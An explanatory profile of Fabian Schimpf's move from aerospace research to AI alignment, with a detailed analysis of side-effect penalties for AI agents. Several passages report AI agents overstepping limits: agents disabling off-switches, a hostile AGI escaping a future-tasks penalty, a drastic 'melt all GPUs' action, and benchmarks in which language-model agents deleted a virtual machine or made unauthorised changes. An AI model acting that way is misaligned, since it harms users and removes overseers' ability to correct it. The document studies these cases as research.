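# Fabian Schimpf: from aerospace engineering to AI alignment research

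## Who is Fabian Schimpf, and what did they work on before AI alignment?

Fabian Schimpf is an aerospace engineer from the University of Stuttgart in Germany who moved in 2022 into AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Schimpf entered the field through AI Safety Camp and the PIBBSS summer fellowship, two programmes for newcomers, and later continued on a personal grant. Their public alignment work includes a post on the side effects of AI agents, written with Lukas Fluri, and an argument that alignment researchers should care about robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving as intended on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. Schimpf's public record is small, and a good part of it is engineering papers.

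According to their personal website, last updated in January 2024, Schimpf studied aerospace engineering at Stuttgart and interned at NASA. They then worked at the university's Flight Mechanics and Controls lab on pilotless soaring gliders and asteroid exploration. Of the ten publications they count, three are about soaring, four about asteroids, comets and other small bodies, two about the comfort of people in helicopters, and one about coordinating groups of aircraft. Schimpf is first author of three, and Walter Fichter of the University of Stuttgart is a co-author of all ten.

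### Soaring as a learning problem

A soaring glider stays up by finding rising air. Mohamadi and Kara (2026), in *SKYSURF*, describe how the lift arises: the sun heats the ground unevenly, the air above the warmer patches becomes less dense than the air around it, and it rises in columns called thermals. A glider circles in a thermal to gain height, then leaves and trades the height for distance. For their own simulations Mohamadi and Kara use the Gedeon model, which gives the vertical wind speed at a distance $d$ from the centre of a thermal of radius $r$. Leaving out the factor they add for the thermal's age, it is

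$$V(d) = V_0\, e^{-d^2/r^2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)$$

where $V_0$ is the speed at the centre. Halfway out, the lift is down to about 58% of its peak. At distance $r$ it is zero, and beyond that the air sinks. So a glider has to find the thermal and also circle close to its middle, and it has little time to do either, because thermals form, break up or drift off with the wind within minutes, as Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues, in *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, point out.

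The Stuttgart lab worked on a competitive version of the problem, GPS Triangle racing, in which pilots fly model gliders round a triangular course for as many laps as possible. They must round the turn points in the right order but may otherwise fly wherever they expect lift. According to the British model-flying association, BMFA, the best current glider completes fewer than five laps in still air and lands in under 15 minutes. A good score therefore depends on stopping to climb, which takes time away from flying laps.

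Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, suits this kind of conflict. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For a glider, the state might include its position, height and speed, and what it has learned about nearby thermals. The actions are steering commands, such as how far to bank. Because nobody can predict the air exactly, the transition probabilities describe where the glider is likely to be a moment later, given its state and action. The reward could be the distance covered along the course. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count.

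A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To compare actions under a policy $\pi$ one can use the Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

An invented example shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ affects the choices of a glider that is losing altitude. If it presses on, it earns a reward of 1 in each of the next three steps and then has to land. If it stops to circle, it earns nothing for two steps and then 1 in each of the following eight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the Q-value is about 2.9 for pressing on and 6.1 for circling, so the agent should circle. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the Q-values are about 1.75 and 0.5, so the agent presses on and lands early.

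Q-learning is one algorithm that learns these values directly. The agent keeps an estimate for each state and action, and after every step it moves that estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In *Empirical evaluation of a Q-Learning Algorithm for Model-free Autonomous Soaring*, Lecarpentier, Rapp and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to steer a glider by adjusting its bank and sideslip angles, and found that it could lengthen flights even while the updrafts were changing.

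The same example shows where alignment comes in. If the reward counts only distance along the course, an agent gains nothing by keeping clear of another glider, unless a collision would reduce the distance it covers. The designer cares about the other glider, but the reward doesn't reflect that. Mohamadi and Kara, writing purely as engineers, note that the choice of reward function greatly influences how a learning aircraft behaves. Alignment researchers study the general gap between what designers care about and what the reward measures, including for systems whose designers could not list everything they care about.

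### A policy for cross-country flight

Stefan Notter, Schimpf and Fichter presented a first version of their racing system in 2021 at AIAA Scitech, a large American aerospace conference. The full account, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Approach for Autonomous Cross-Country Soaring*, has G. Müller as a fourth author and appeared in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics* in 2023. They modelled the race as a Markov decision process and the glider with three degrees of freedom, so the simulator follows the aircraft's path but leaves out the details of its rotation. Unlike simpler models, theirs makes no simplifying assumptions about the wind field or the glider's velocity relative to the air.

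They then divided the race into subtasks. In this kind of hierarchical scheme, a higher-level policy chooses which subtask to pursue, and lower-level policies do the steering. The lab's code page, the University of Stuttgart's *RL CrossCountrySoaring*, lists the subtasks as covering distance, exploiting updrafts and mapping the surroundings. Splitting the problem up helps because the decisions run on different timescales. Staying near the core of a thermal takes constant small corrections, whereas leaving it for the next turn point is a single decision whose result may not be clear for minutes. An agent learning both at once from the final lap count would get very little information about which of its thousands of small movements had mattered.

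The group trained the policy with stochastic gradient ascent, which changes the policy's parameters in small steps, each in a direction estimated to raise the expected reward. They added no further hand-written rules. A rule such as "circle whenever the climb rate exceeds a fixed value" would ignore the distance to the next turn point and how much height the glider has to spare. Mohamadi and Kara similarly criticise soaring systems that assign tasks by rule of thumb, because the resulting behaviour tends to be short-sighted. They also criticise reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns from data it collects itself can get stuck if the data are poor, and it may take several training runs to get a usable result.

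A real glider also has to work out where the thermals are, using only what it measures in flight. The lab already had a method for this, from a paper Schimpf did not co-author. In *Multiple Thermal Updraft Estimation and Observability Analysis*, Notter, Groß and colleagues (2020) used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the location and strength of the thermals and gives more weight to those that agree with the measurements. They tested it on flight data from a glider circling in real updrafts.

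The group put the estimator and the learned policy on a small computer aboard an unpiloted glider and flew it. They report that the flight tests validated the transfer of the policy from simulation to real cross-country soaring. This is the paper's most important result, because real air is less regular than simulated air, and a policy that does well in simulation can fail in flight. Notter was first author and Schimpf second author of both versions of the paper. Notter also wrote a thesis on the whole system, including the mapping, titled *Learning-Based Motion Planning with Multiple Thermal Updraft Mapping for Autonomous Cross-Country Soaring*.

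### Several aircraft at once

Schimpf led the lab's 2021 paper on groups of gliders, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Thermalling in Updrafts*. Thermalling is pilots' term for circling in a thermal. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Autonomous Soaring* page, cooperation between several gliders makes soaring even harder. One reason applies to multi-agent learning in general. Each glider's environment includes the other gliders, so it keeps changing while they learn, and a manoeuvre that was safe may become unsafe as their behaviour changes. Soaring in groups remains difficult. In *A scalable reinforcement learning framework for multi-UAV autonomous soaring*, Qiu, Wan and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods often scale poorly and rely heavily on explicit structures for interaction between the aircraft.

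Schimpf's next paper on groups of vehicles, written with Notter, A. Ahmad and Fichter, was *Attention-Based Spatial Encoding for Multi Agent Coordination* (2023). It moves from soaring to the problem of aircraft and drones that must each reach a target location without colliding. The number of vehicles varies, and they do not share their intended routes, which keeps radio traffic to a minimum.

The varying number is awkward for a neural network, because a standard network takes an input of fixed size. A common way round it, and the one the group chose as the baseline to beat, is a Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM). It can read in the neighbouring vehicles one after another and keep a running summary, but the summary may then depend on the order in which they came. Schimpf and the co-authors borrowed attention instead, the mechanism inside the Transformer networks that process language.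 In its usual form, the network computes a vector $v_i$ describing each neighbour $i$ and a score $e_i$ for how relevant that neighbour is, and then forms a weighted sum:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_j e^{e_j}}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $z$ has the same length for any number of neighbours. Reinforcement learning then trains the network to steer using $z$ as a summary of the neighbours.

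In simulation, the group found that their method performed better than the LSTM baseline, scaled better and was more interpretable, meaning that a person could more easily understand what the network was doing. They call the results state of the art, which is a strong claim for a comparison with one competitor in simulated traffic. The interpretability claim is more interesting, given what Schimpf did next. An engineer can read the attention weights to see which neighbour counted most when a vehicle turned. This falls short of an explanation, because the weights show what went into the summary but not how the rest of the network used it.

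### Asteroids and comets

The work on small bodies was less about learning than about acting on poor information. Martin, Caroselli and colleagues explain in *PIONEERING THE SMALL BODIES FRONTIERS* that missions close to asteroids and comets are complex and rare because they need a great deal of human monitoring and processing to fly safely. Their team came from Airbus, Stuttgart and the Technical University of Dresden, and several of its members also wrote a paper with Schimpf on guidance, navigation and control for Astrone, a craft meant to move about on such bodies. Operators on Earth cannot steer a craft like that by hand because a radio signal may take many minutes each way, so the craft has to judge the terrain from its own sensors.

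Schimpf was first author of one paper in this group, *Robust Landing Site Selection for Flight over Small Solar System Bodies*, presented at AIAA Scitech in 2022, and co-authored others on planning a craft's motion from sensor data and on saving energy during flight. In control engineering, a "robust" system still performs acceptably when its model of the world or its measurements are somewhat wrong. Machine-learning researchers use the word in a related sense, but often have in mind an opponent who deliberately picks the worst possible input. This second sense is the one that matters in Schimpf's later writing.

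Several tools from this earlier work carried over to alignment research. The MDP and the Q-value are part of the basis for the post on side effects, which is about changing an agent's reward so that it does less harm while pursuing its goal. Schimpf had also trained agents in a simulator and worked on a system whose designers then had to find out whether its behaviour held up in real weather. Schimpf's multi-agent work had covered the case where each agent must allow for others without access to their plans.

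The two careers overlapped. Schimpf moved into alignment in 2022, and a seminar list from the University of Stuttgart (2022) lists a talk by Schimpf on attention-based spatial encoding on 16 May that year. Papers with Stuttgart colleagues, including the two on helicopters, were still coming out in 2023.

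## How did Schimpf move into alignment research?

Schimpf came into alignment through the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which teams of newcomers carry out AI safety projects. Adam Shimi (2021) announced in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* that the camp would run online from January to May, with one hour of work on a normal weekday and seven on a weekend "sprint" day, which was light enough to fit around a job. Shimi organised that year's camp with Remmelt Ellen, Sai Joseph and Kristi Uustalu.

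### AI Safety Camp 2022

AI Safety Camp had just changed its format. In earlier editions, teams chose their own topic and then tried to find a mentor who knew something about it. By 2022, the mentors, among them the alignment researchers John Wentworth, Beth Barnes and Stuart Armstrong, each picked an open problem, and people applied to work on it. The camp's programme coordinator described the change in a comment under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay by an independent alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors from earlier years. The coordinator said that progress so far was mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, three others were somewhat to very positive, and at least half of the teams had ended up exploring angles that their mentors had not planned.

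Schimpf worked with Lukas Fluri, another participant. Their post, *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri, 2022), came out on 6 May, ten days before Schimpf's seminar talk at Stuttgart on coordinating aircraft. They had set out to examine the best existing methods for limiting an agent's side effects. After months of discussion, they write, they realised they were confused about how anyone could use these methods outside the small grid-like test worlds common in that research. The post lists the open problems that came out of this confusion, with arguments but no experiments.

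Through the camp, the two newcomers got comments on their drafts from several people named in the post's acknowledgements, including Armstrong, the organisers Ellen and Shimi, and Alex Turner, who had developed one of the three methods the post criticises. It is unclear from the post whether any of them was the pair's mentor. Armstrong is listed first, but the names are in alphabetical order, so this does not indicate that he was.

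Such posts are a poor main measure of the camp's value. The interviewer for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* had expected the camp to be valuable mainly for helping people signal their ability to future employers and collaborators. After the interviews, the interviewer attributed about 35% of its value to testing whether alignment research suited participants, 30% to signalling and only 15% to the research itself. Participants said that the camp was fairly short and that they mostly wanted to produce something they could be proud of. Mentors mattered less than the interviewer had expected, since most had little time and served as occasional advisers and proofreaders. The coordinator thought these weights were about right for the first five editions but added that meeting other aspiring researchers had mattered a lot for some people's careers, for example by letting them hear about a possible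 grant. These accounts predate the switch to problems chosen by mentors, so they apply only loosely to Schimpf's year.

The interviewer describes the camp's typical participants as people with good machine-learning skills who already accept the case for alignment but have little research experience, roughly like students early in a doctorate. Schimpf did not quite fit this description, having already been first author of two conference papers, one of them on reinforcement learning. The camp gave Schimpf a first publication in alignment. They seem to have thought well of the programme. Commenting on someone else's overview of the field, they asked why the section on training and mentoring programmes had left the camp out.

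### The PIBBSS fellowship

The next programme, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), was more demanding. It pairs researchers from other fields with alignment mentors, on the premise that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems, markets and other complex systems may know things that alignment researchers don't. For its first summer fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS asked for graduate research experience in such a field and promised each fellow a concrete project with an established alignment researcher.

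Schimpf's participation in the fellowship is much harder to document than their participation in the camp, which the camp post confirms. Schimpf's website mentions neither programme, and the organisers' retrospective on the fellowship discusses the group as a whole and refers readers elsewhere for the names. Schimpf's participation in the fellowship is therefore unconfirmed, and their mentor and project are unknown.

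According to PIBBSS, the fellowship lasted 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September, and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows received $3,000 a month and help with travel and accommodation, and could work from a shared office in Prague. Before they started, a six-week reading group introduced them to the risks of advanced AI. They then had weekly check-ins, a talk roughly every two weeks, and two research retreats, one outside Oxford and the other near Prague.

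The organisers also break down the fellows by field, listing approximately five people in philosophy, four in neuroscience and four in physics and complex systems, with the rest in biology, economics, chemistry and computational social science. The numbers add up to 20 without an entry for engineering. Schimpf could still have been a fellow, because the organisers could have counted his work on flight control and groups of interacting gliders under complex systems.

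The organisers viewed the summer favourably overall. They judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers' main reservation was that too little of the progress had been written up for others to read. They suspected that academic habits were partly to blame, because fellows aimed for papers when forum posts would have got their ideas discussed sooner. They also admitted that they had not taught enough technical machine learning, which held back projects that tried to connect other fields to current AI methods.

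These are the organisers' own judgements, published while they were applying for money to run the programme again. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figures on progress, because the retrospective does not go into individual results. A reader who asked for more information on past projects, in a comment under PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, was told that most fellows were still working towards publication and that the organisers would not share specifics without the fellows' permission.

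The few examples in the retrospective include a study of how robust humans are to corruption or "mind-hacking" by future AI systems. PIBBSS does not say whose project it was. Schimpf later took an interest in robustness, but the theme is common enough in alignment that this is only weak evidence the project was Schimpf's.

### A grant to study the limits of predictability

In March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety, decided to award Schimpf 28,875 dollars. According to its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the grant was a six-month stipend for alignment research, including independent research on the limits of predictability.

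The best clue to what Schimpf wanted to predict is in the camp post. In it, Schimpf and Fluri suggest that future work seek a better understanding of "the boundaries of what could be known", because an agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions cannot reliably avoid harmful ones. Schimpf brought up "the problem of predictability" again in a later discussion of whether people could approve the plans of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

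Chaotic systems, which the post discusses, show why such limits can be stubborn. In a chaotic system, a small initial error $\delta_0$ in measuring the present state grows roughly exponentially at a rate $\lambda$. If a forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, it is good for a time of about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast surprisingly little. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by under a week, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements faces the same limit. We can only guess whether Schimpf's project took this route, but the subject would have suited someone who had worked on gliders in shifting air and on landing craft with imperfect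 sensors.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those it did not reject at first glance, which implies that it rejected about a quarter at that first stage. The odds were probably somewhat worse by the time of Schimpf's grant. Bergal and colleagues report that applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, and that the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022.

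The award was some recognition, but not a rare distinction, and little can be inferred from it about the fund's view of the research idea, because the report explains the reasoning for only a small share of its 327 grants, and not for Schimpf's. Even a large grant did not always mean agreement. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, recommended $220,000 for Alex Turner despite disagreeing quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research, because he thought the work was good and more insightful than he had expected.

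Several other people from AI Safety Camp received money from the fund in the same period. The descriptions of three grants below mention the camp. The description of Nikiforos Pittaras's grant does not, but the grant matches a 2022 camp project on agents that betray one another, listed on the personal page *AI Safety Activities*.

| Recipient | Work | Amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Wang | Camp project on human dogmatism and its impact on training | $2,000 | April 2022 |
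| Jan Kirchner | Language models as tools for alignment, within the camp | $10,000 | May 2022 |
| Nikiforos Pittaras | Penalising betrayal by reinforcement learning agents | $14,300 | May 2022 |
| Jacques Thibodeau | Three more months on a camp project to build an alignment dataset and a research tool | $22,000 | June 2022 |
| Fabian Schimpf | Six months of alignment research, including the limits of predictability | $28,875 | March 2023 |

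Schimpf's grant was the largest of the five, although at about 4,800 dollars a month it paid less than Thibodeau's, at about 7,300. The other four grants paid for particular projects tied to the camp, while Schimpf's came later and paid for a period of independent work almost a year after the camp had ended. Six-month stipends varied widely at the time, and the size of Schimpf's was unremarkable. In March and April 2023 the fund awarded 50,000 dollars to Rusheb Shah, 26,150 to Kane Nicholson and 11,000 to Alfred Harwood.

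The same fund also paid for the programmes that brought people like Schimpf into the field. It gave PIBBSS $180,200 in June 2022 to take more fellows than planned and set up a local residency, and another $100,000 in March 2023 for six additional fellows. In December 2022 it gave AI Safety Camp $72,500 for participants' stipends at the next edition. A newcomer could therefore go through a training programme and then a first period of independent research on money from a single source. This made the path easier to follow, but it also gave one small group of grantmakers a large say in who could continue.

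### Latest known role

When Schimpf last updated their website, in January 2024, they wrote that they had pivoted to full-time machine-learning research. They were living on a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, with support and mentorship from Andrea Iannelli at the University of Stuttgart. They mention the university's flight-mechanics lab only as a past employer, so they were apparently an independent researcher by then.

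Six months from March 2023 would have ended around September, yet the website still mentioned current support in January. The stipend may have started later than March, which was when the fund made its decision. Schimpf may also have received a second grant, which the payout report would not show because it stops at the end of April 2023. A renewal would have come when the fund was short of money. In July 2023 it had about 993,000 dollars in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and had put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. Schimpf may instead have changed the date at the foot of the page without revising the text above it.

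Their interests had also changed. Schimpf wrote on the website that a better understanding of robustness in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) could help improve interpretability (the study of what goes on inside such networks). They called this a promising way to make sure that AI "will robustly benefit humankind" and did not mention predictability. The page still listed no alignment publications, but in the blog section they wrote that new posts were on the way.

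## What did Schimpf and Lukas Fluri argue about AI side effects?

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a post they wrote at AI Safety Camp, Schimpf and Fluri discuss negative side effects, the harm an agent does while pursuing its task because its reward doesn't account for what it harms. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly may walk straight through a vase. Its designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains a carpet, a cat and many other things the penalty doesn't cover. Schimpf and Fluri argue that the world has practically infinitely many states, that people can give reliable values to only a few of them, and that ignoring the others can be catastrophic. An agent therefore needs a general form of caution that covers things nobody thought to list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem,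 argues that such caution should help because the world already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

Side-effect minimization methods are meant to build this caution into the reward. Schimpf and Fluri counted about ten approaches, picked three they considered state of the art, and concluded that none was ready for real-world use.

### Three ways to discourage side effects

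All three methods measure what the agent can still achieve after acting and compare it with a baseline, usually the agent doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising an agent for putting states of the world out of reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

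where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is simply the best available chance of ever reaching $y$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; R(s'_t; s_i) - R(s_t; s_i)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state, which the agent would be in if it had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent maximises its task reward minus $\lambda d_{RR}$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much side effects count.

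As an invented example, suppose a room has ten possible states, five of which need an intact vase. A shortcut that breaks the vase earns 1.0, and a detour round it earns 0.8. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking the vase puts five of the ten states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the shortcut scores 0.5 and the detour 0.8, so the agent takes the detour. If the weight is 0.2, the shortcut scores 0.9 and the agent breaks the vase. The designer can protect the vase without mentioning it by choosing a weight above 0.4.

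Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of $N$ auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random, and penalises an action that changes how well the agent could do on them. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the post gives the penalty as

$$d_{AUP}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

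The original paper divides the sum by a scaling term instead of by $N$, so that the size of the auxiliary rewards matters less. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals also stays able to pursue the one its designers failed to write down. In one of the small gridworlds used for testing, five random reward functions were enough. The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. A penalty on losses alone would not apply when an agent disables its off-switch, because that agent can do more than one that people have shut down.

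Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus for staying able to carry out a later task, such as putting flowers in the vase:

$$r_{aux}(s_T, s'_T) = \lambda\, D(s_T)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\right]$$

$N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach goal $i$ from state $s$, and $D$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that. This time $s'_T$ comes from simulating an agent that has done nothing since the start. A goal counts only if both the real agent and the idle one could reach it. Without this filter, an agent would have a reason to take food from someone about to eat it, because once the food is eaten, later tasks involving it are impossible. In the vase example, ignoring discounting, the bonus is 1 after the detour and 0.5 after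 the shortcut. With a weight of 1, the totals are 1.8 and 1.5, so the agent again takes the detour.

### The verdicts

Schimpf and Fluri set three requirements for real-world use and derive each from a list of premises. They base their verdicts on how the methods work and on what the inventors had published.

| Method | Guarantees before first contact with the real world | Partial observability and chaos | No blanket ban on high-impact actions |
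|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Not met | Not met | Not met, though results vary with the baseline |
| Attainable utility preservation | Partial credit, for a convergence proof and for guidance on choosing the weight | Not met, though it may not need full observability | Not met |
| Future tasks | Not met | Not met | Not met, and a hostile AI could disable the bonus |

### Safety at first contact

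Developers cannot guarantee that an AGI is prepared when it first acts in the real world, because every test environment leaves something out and the AI might betray them later. Even a robot fetching coffee might trample a child. Schimpf and Fluri conclude that protection against side effects has to work fully from the first moment. All three methods fail this requirement because the agent must first learn its Q-values or reachabilities. If it learns them in simulation, they may be wrong for the real world, and if it learns them in the real world, nothing protects people in the meantime.

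Tests of attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life, support this. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, then used a million more to learn the auxiliary Q-values before they started training with the penalty. They acknowledge that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

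The partial credit for this method looks generous. The theorem by Turner and colleagues shows that the Q-values settle, with probability 1, if the agent keeps exploring indefinitely. That concerns the end of learning, whereas first contact comes near the start. The guidance is to lower the weight until the agent becomes useful, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is too careless. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who lowers the weight in steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. This could happen in the vase example if the detour also put four of the ten states out of reach. The agent would then take the shortcut at any weight below 2 and stay put at any weight above 2, so no weight would reliably make it take the detour.

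The post describes the future tasks approach as having only empirical support, which is a little unfair. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline. This rules out one bad incentive, though it doesn't make first contact safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. Its method raises the weight after failures to keep the long-run failure rate near a chosen target, but failures can still happen early on.

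Recent tests of language-model agents make the premise about simple tasks plausible. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which tested agents on Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, reports that GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks each, involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The benchmark counts any unauthorised change, harmful or not, and newer models may do better. It also does not test the three methods, so it does not show whether a penalty would have helped.

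### Acting on incomplete information

Schimpf and Fluri base their requirement about chaos on the fact that people care about delayed effects, so an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. Outside board games, almost everything is only partly observable, and physics limits how well anyone can measure it. Schimpf and Fluri infer that even an AGI with a complete set of human values would cause side effects, because it would not know all the consequences of its actions. This goes further than Lindner and colleagues, who consider only side effects that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward. If Schimpf and Fluri are right, better reward design can solve only part of the problem.

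Relative reachability scales worst because it averages over every state in the world. Krakovna and colleagues themselves call the exact form intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Methods that look only one step ahead also miss delayed damage, such as when a vase dropped from a skyscraper stays intact until it lands. The usual remedy is to simulate the future with and without the action. Schimpf and Fluri object that errors accumulate until such simulations are useless, and that the future tasks method is affected most because it simulates an idle agent from the beginning.

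The long simulation makes this method the most exposed to uncertainty, but it also lets the method handle delayed effects correctly. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind will blow in and knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. If the baseline restarts at every step, it soon includes the broken vase, and the agent has no incentive to shut the door. A baseline that runs from the start still includes the intact vase, so the agent keeps that incentive.

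Schimpf and Fluri also say that the simulations are "impossible to compute properly", but this is too strict a standard, because a rough estimate can still prevent a good deal of damage. In SafeLife, where small disturbances can spread chaotically, Turner and colleagues used learned Q-values without simulating the future. On a task with randomly appearing cells, their agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty and earned 111% of its reward. On the other three tasks, it caused roughly 28%, 63% and 75% as many side effects. Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels used in training and had not yet tried partially observable environments, so the result is mainly evidence about chaos. In the earlier gridworld tests, however, the agent disabled the off-switch when the simulation was left out but not when it was included.

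Lindner, who commented on drafts of the post, and colleagues describe a different problem with chaos. If every movement eventually changes the weather, an agent penalized for differences from the baseline is penalized for every movement, so it does nothing. Better prediction makes this worse because the agent foresees more of the differences. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact courses of events, so that disturbances not caused by the agent average out. To their knowledge, nobody had yet built such a method.

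### Room for drastic action

The remaining requirement, and the most contentious, is that a method should not prevent every high-impact action. Schimpf and Fluri reason that people will want to use an aligned AGI, and that it may have to do something drastic, such as stopping others from building an unaligned one. Their deliberately simplified example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. None of the three methods can by itself distinguish a drastic action that saves humanity from one that stops people switching the AI off.

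All of the methods penalize high-impact actions rather than ban them. If the shortcut earned 1.4 instead of 1.0, an agent with a penalty weight of 1 would break the vase, because doing so would score 0.9 overall, against 0.8 for leaving it intact. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this flexibility because an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Schimpf and Fluri answer that designers cannot foresee every drastic action that might be needed and reward it in advance. That is true, but their position leaves the AI to decide when drastic action is justified. Turner and colleagues wanted the opposite, an agent that stays passive enough for people to correct it. Schimpf and Fluri concede that their requirement may not fit what others want from an AGI, and that the alternative to an AI guardian may be not to develop AGI at all. The disagreement is largely about strategy, so better measures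 of side effects would not settle it.

Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, with no rival AGI, of why a method has to distinguish good impact from bad. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it produces. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

### How a hostile AI could disable future tasks

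The post's most original argument is in its appendix, where Schimpf and Fluri present it as a hypothesis. An AGI has an unsafe reward $r_u$, and the future-task bonus is there to keep it in check. If this AGI did nothing, somebody would build a second, hostile AGI that destroys the earth. The first AGI prevents this. However, the algorithm goes on simulating the idle world, in which nobody stopped the hostile AGI. Once that simulated world is gone, the idle agent can no longer reach any goal, so every term of the bonus is zero and

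$$r = r_u + r_{aux} = r_u + 0$$

whatever the first AGI does. In the vase example, the totals of 1.8 and 1.5 fall to 0.8 for the detour and 1.0 for the shortcut. The agent now breaks the vase at any weight.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the simulation has to predict the hostile AGI, which is in tension with the claim that long simulations are hopelessly uncertain. Second, the unsafe reward has to lead the first AGI to stop its rival, because the bonus gives it no reason to. Third, the destruction has to rule out every goal, while the post's premise covers only the "large majority" of states. Krakovna and colleagues draw goals from all possible states, which would include states of a wrecked world, and the idle agent could reach at least some of those. The bonus would then not be zero, but it would reward the real agent for keeping a wrecked world within reach.

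The weakness is still real, because the baseline starts at the beginning. A baseline that restarts at each step would compare the agent's actions with doing nothing in the rescued world, and would keep protecting vases as long as the hostile AGI stayed stopped. But it would bring back the open-door problem.

### Starting cautious and asking permission

In the comments, a reader pointed to the tension between avoiding bad disruption and allowing good disruption. The reader asked whether the penalty was meant as a prior, a starting assumption that dominates at first and that the agent can learn away. Schimpf thought it sensible to start out more restrictive and compared the idea to regions of attraction in control theory. The region of attraction of a stable state $x^*$ is the set of starting points from which a system returns to it:

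$$\mathcal{A}(x^*) = \{x_0 : x(t) \to x^* \text{ as } t \to \infty\}$$

For an aircraft, this region could be all the disturbances from which it recovers steady flight. Engineers can explore the region from the inside, trying larger disturbances only as they gain evidence that the aircraft will recover. An AI could similarly begin with actions it knows how to undo. The comparison is limited because engineers know what steady flight is, whereas nobody has an equally clear definition of a world free of bad side effects.

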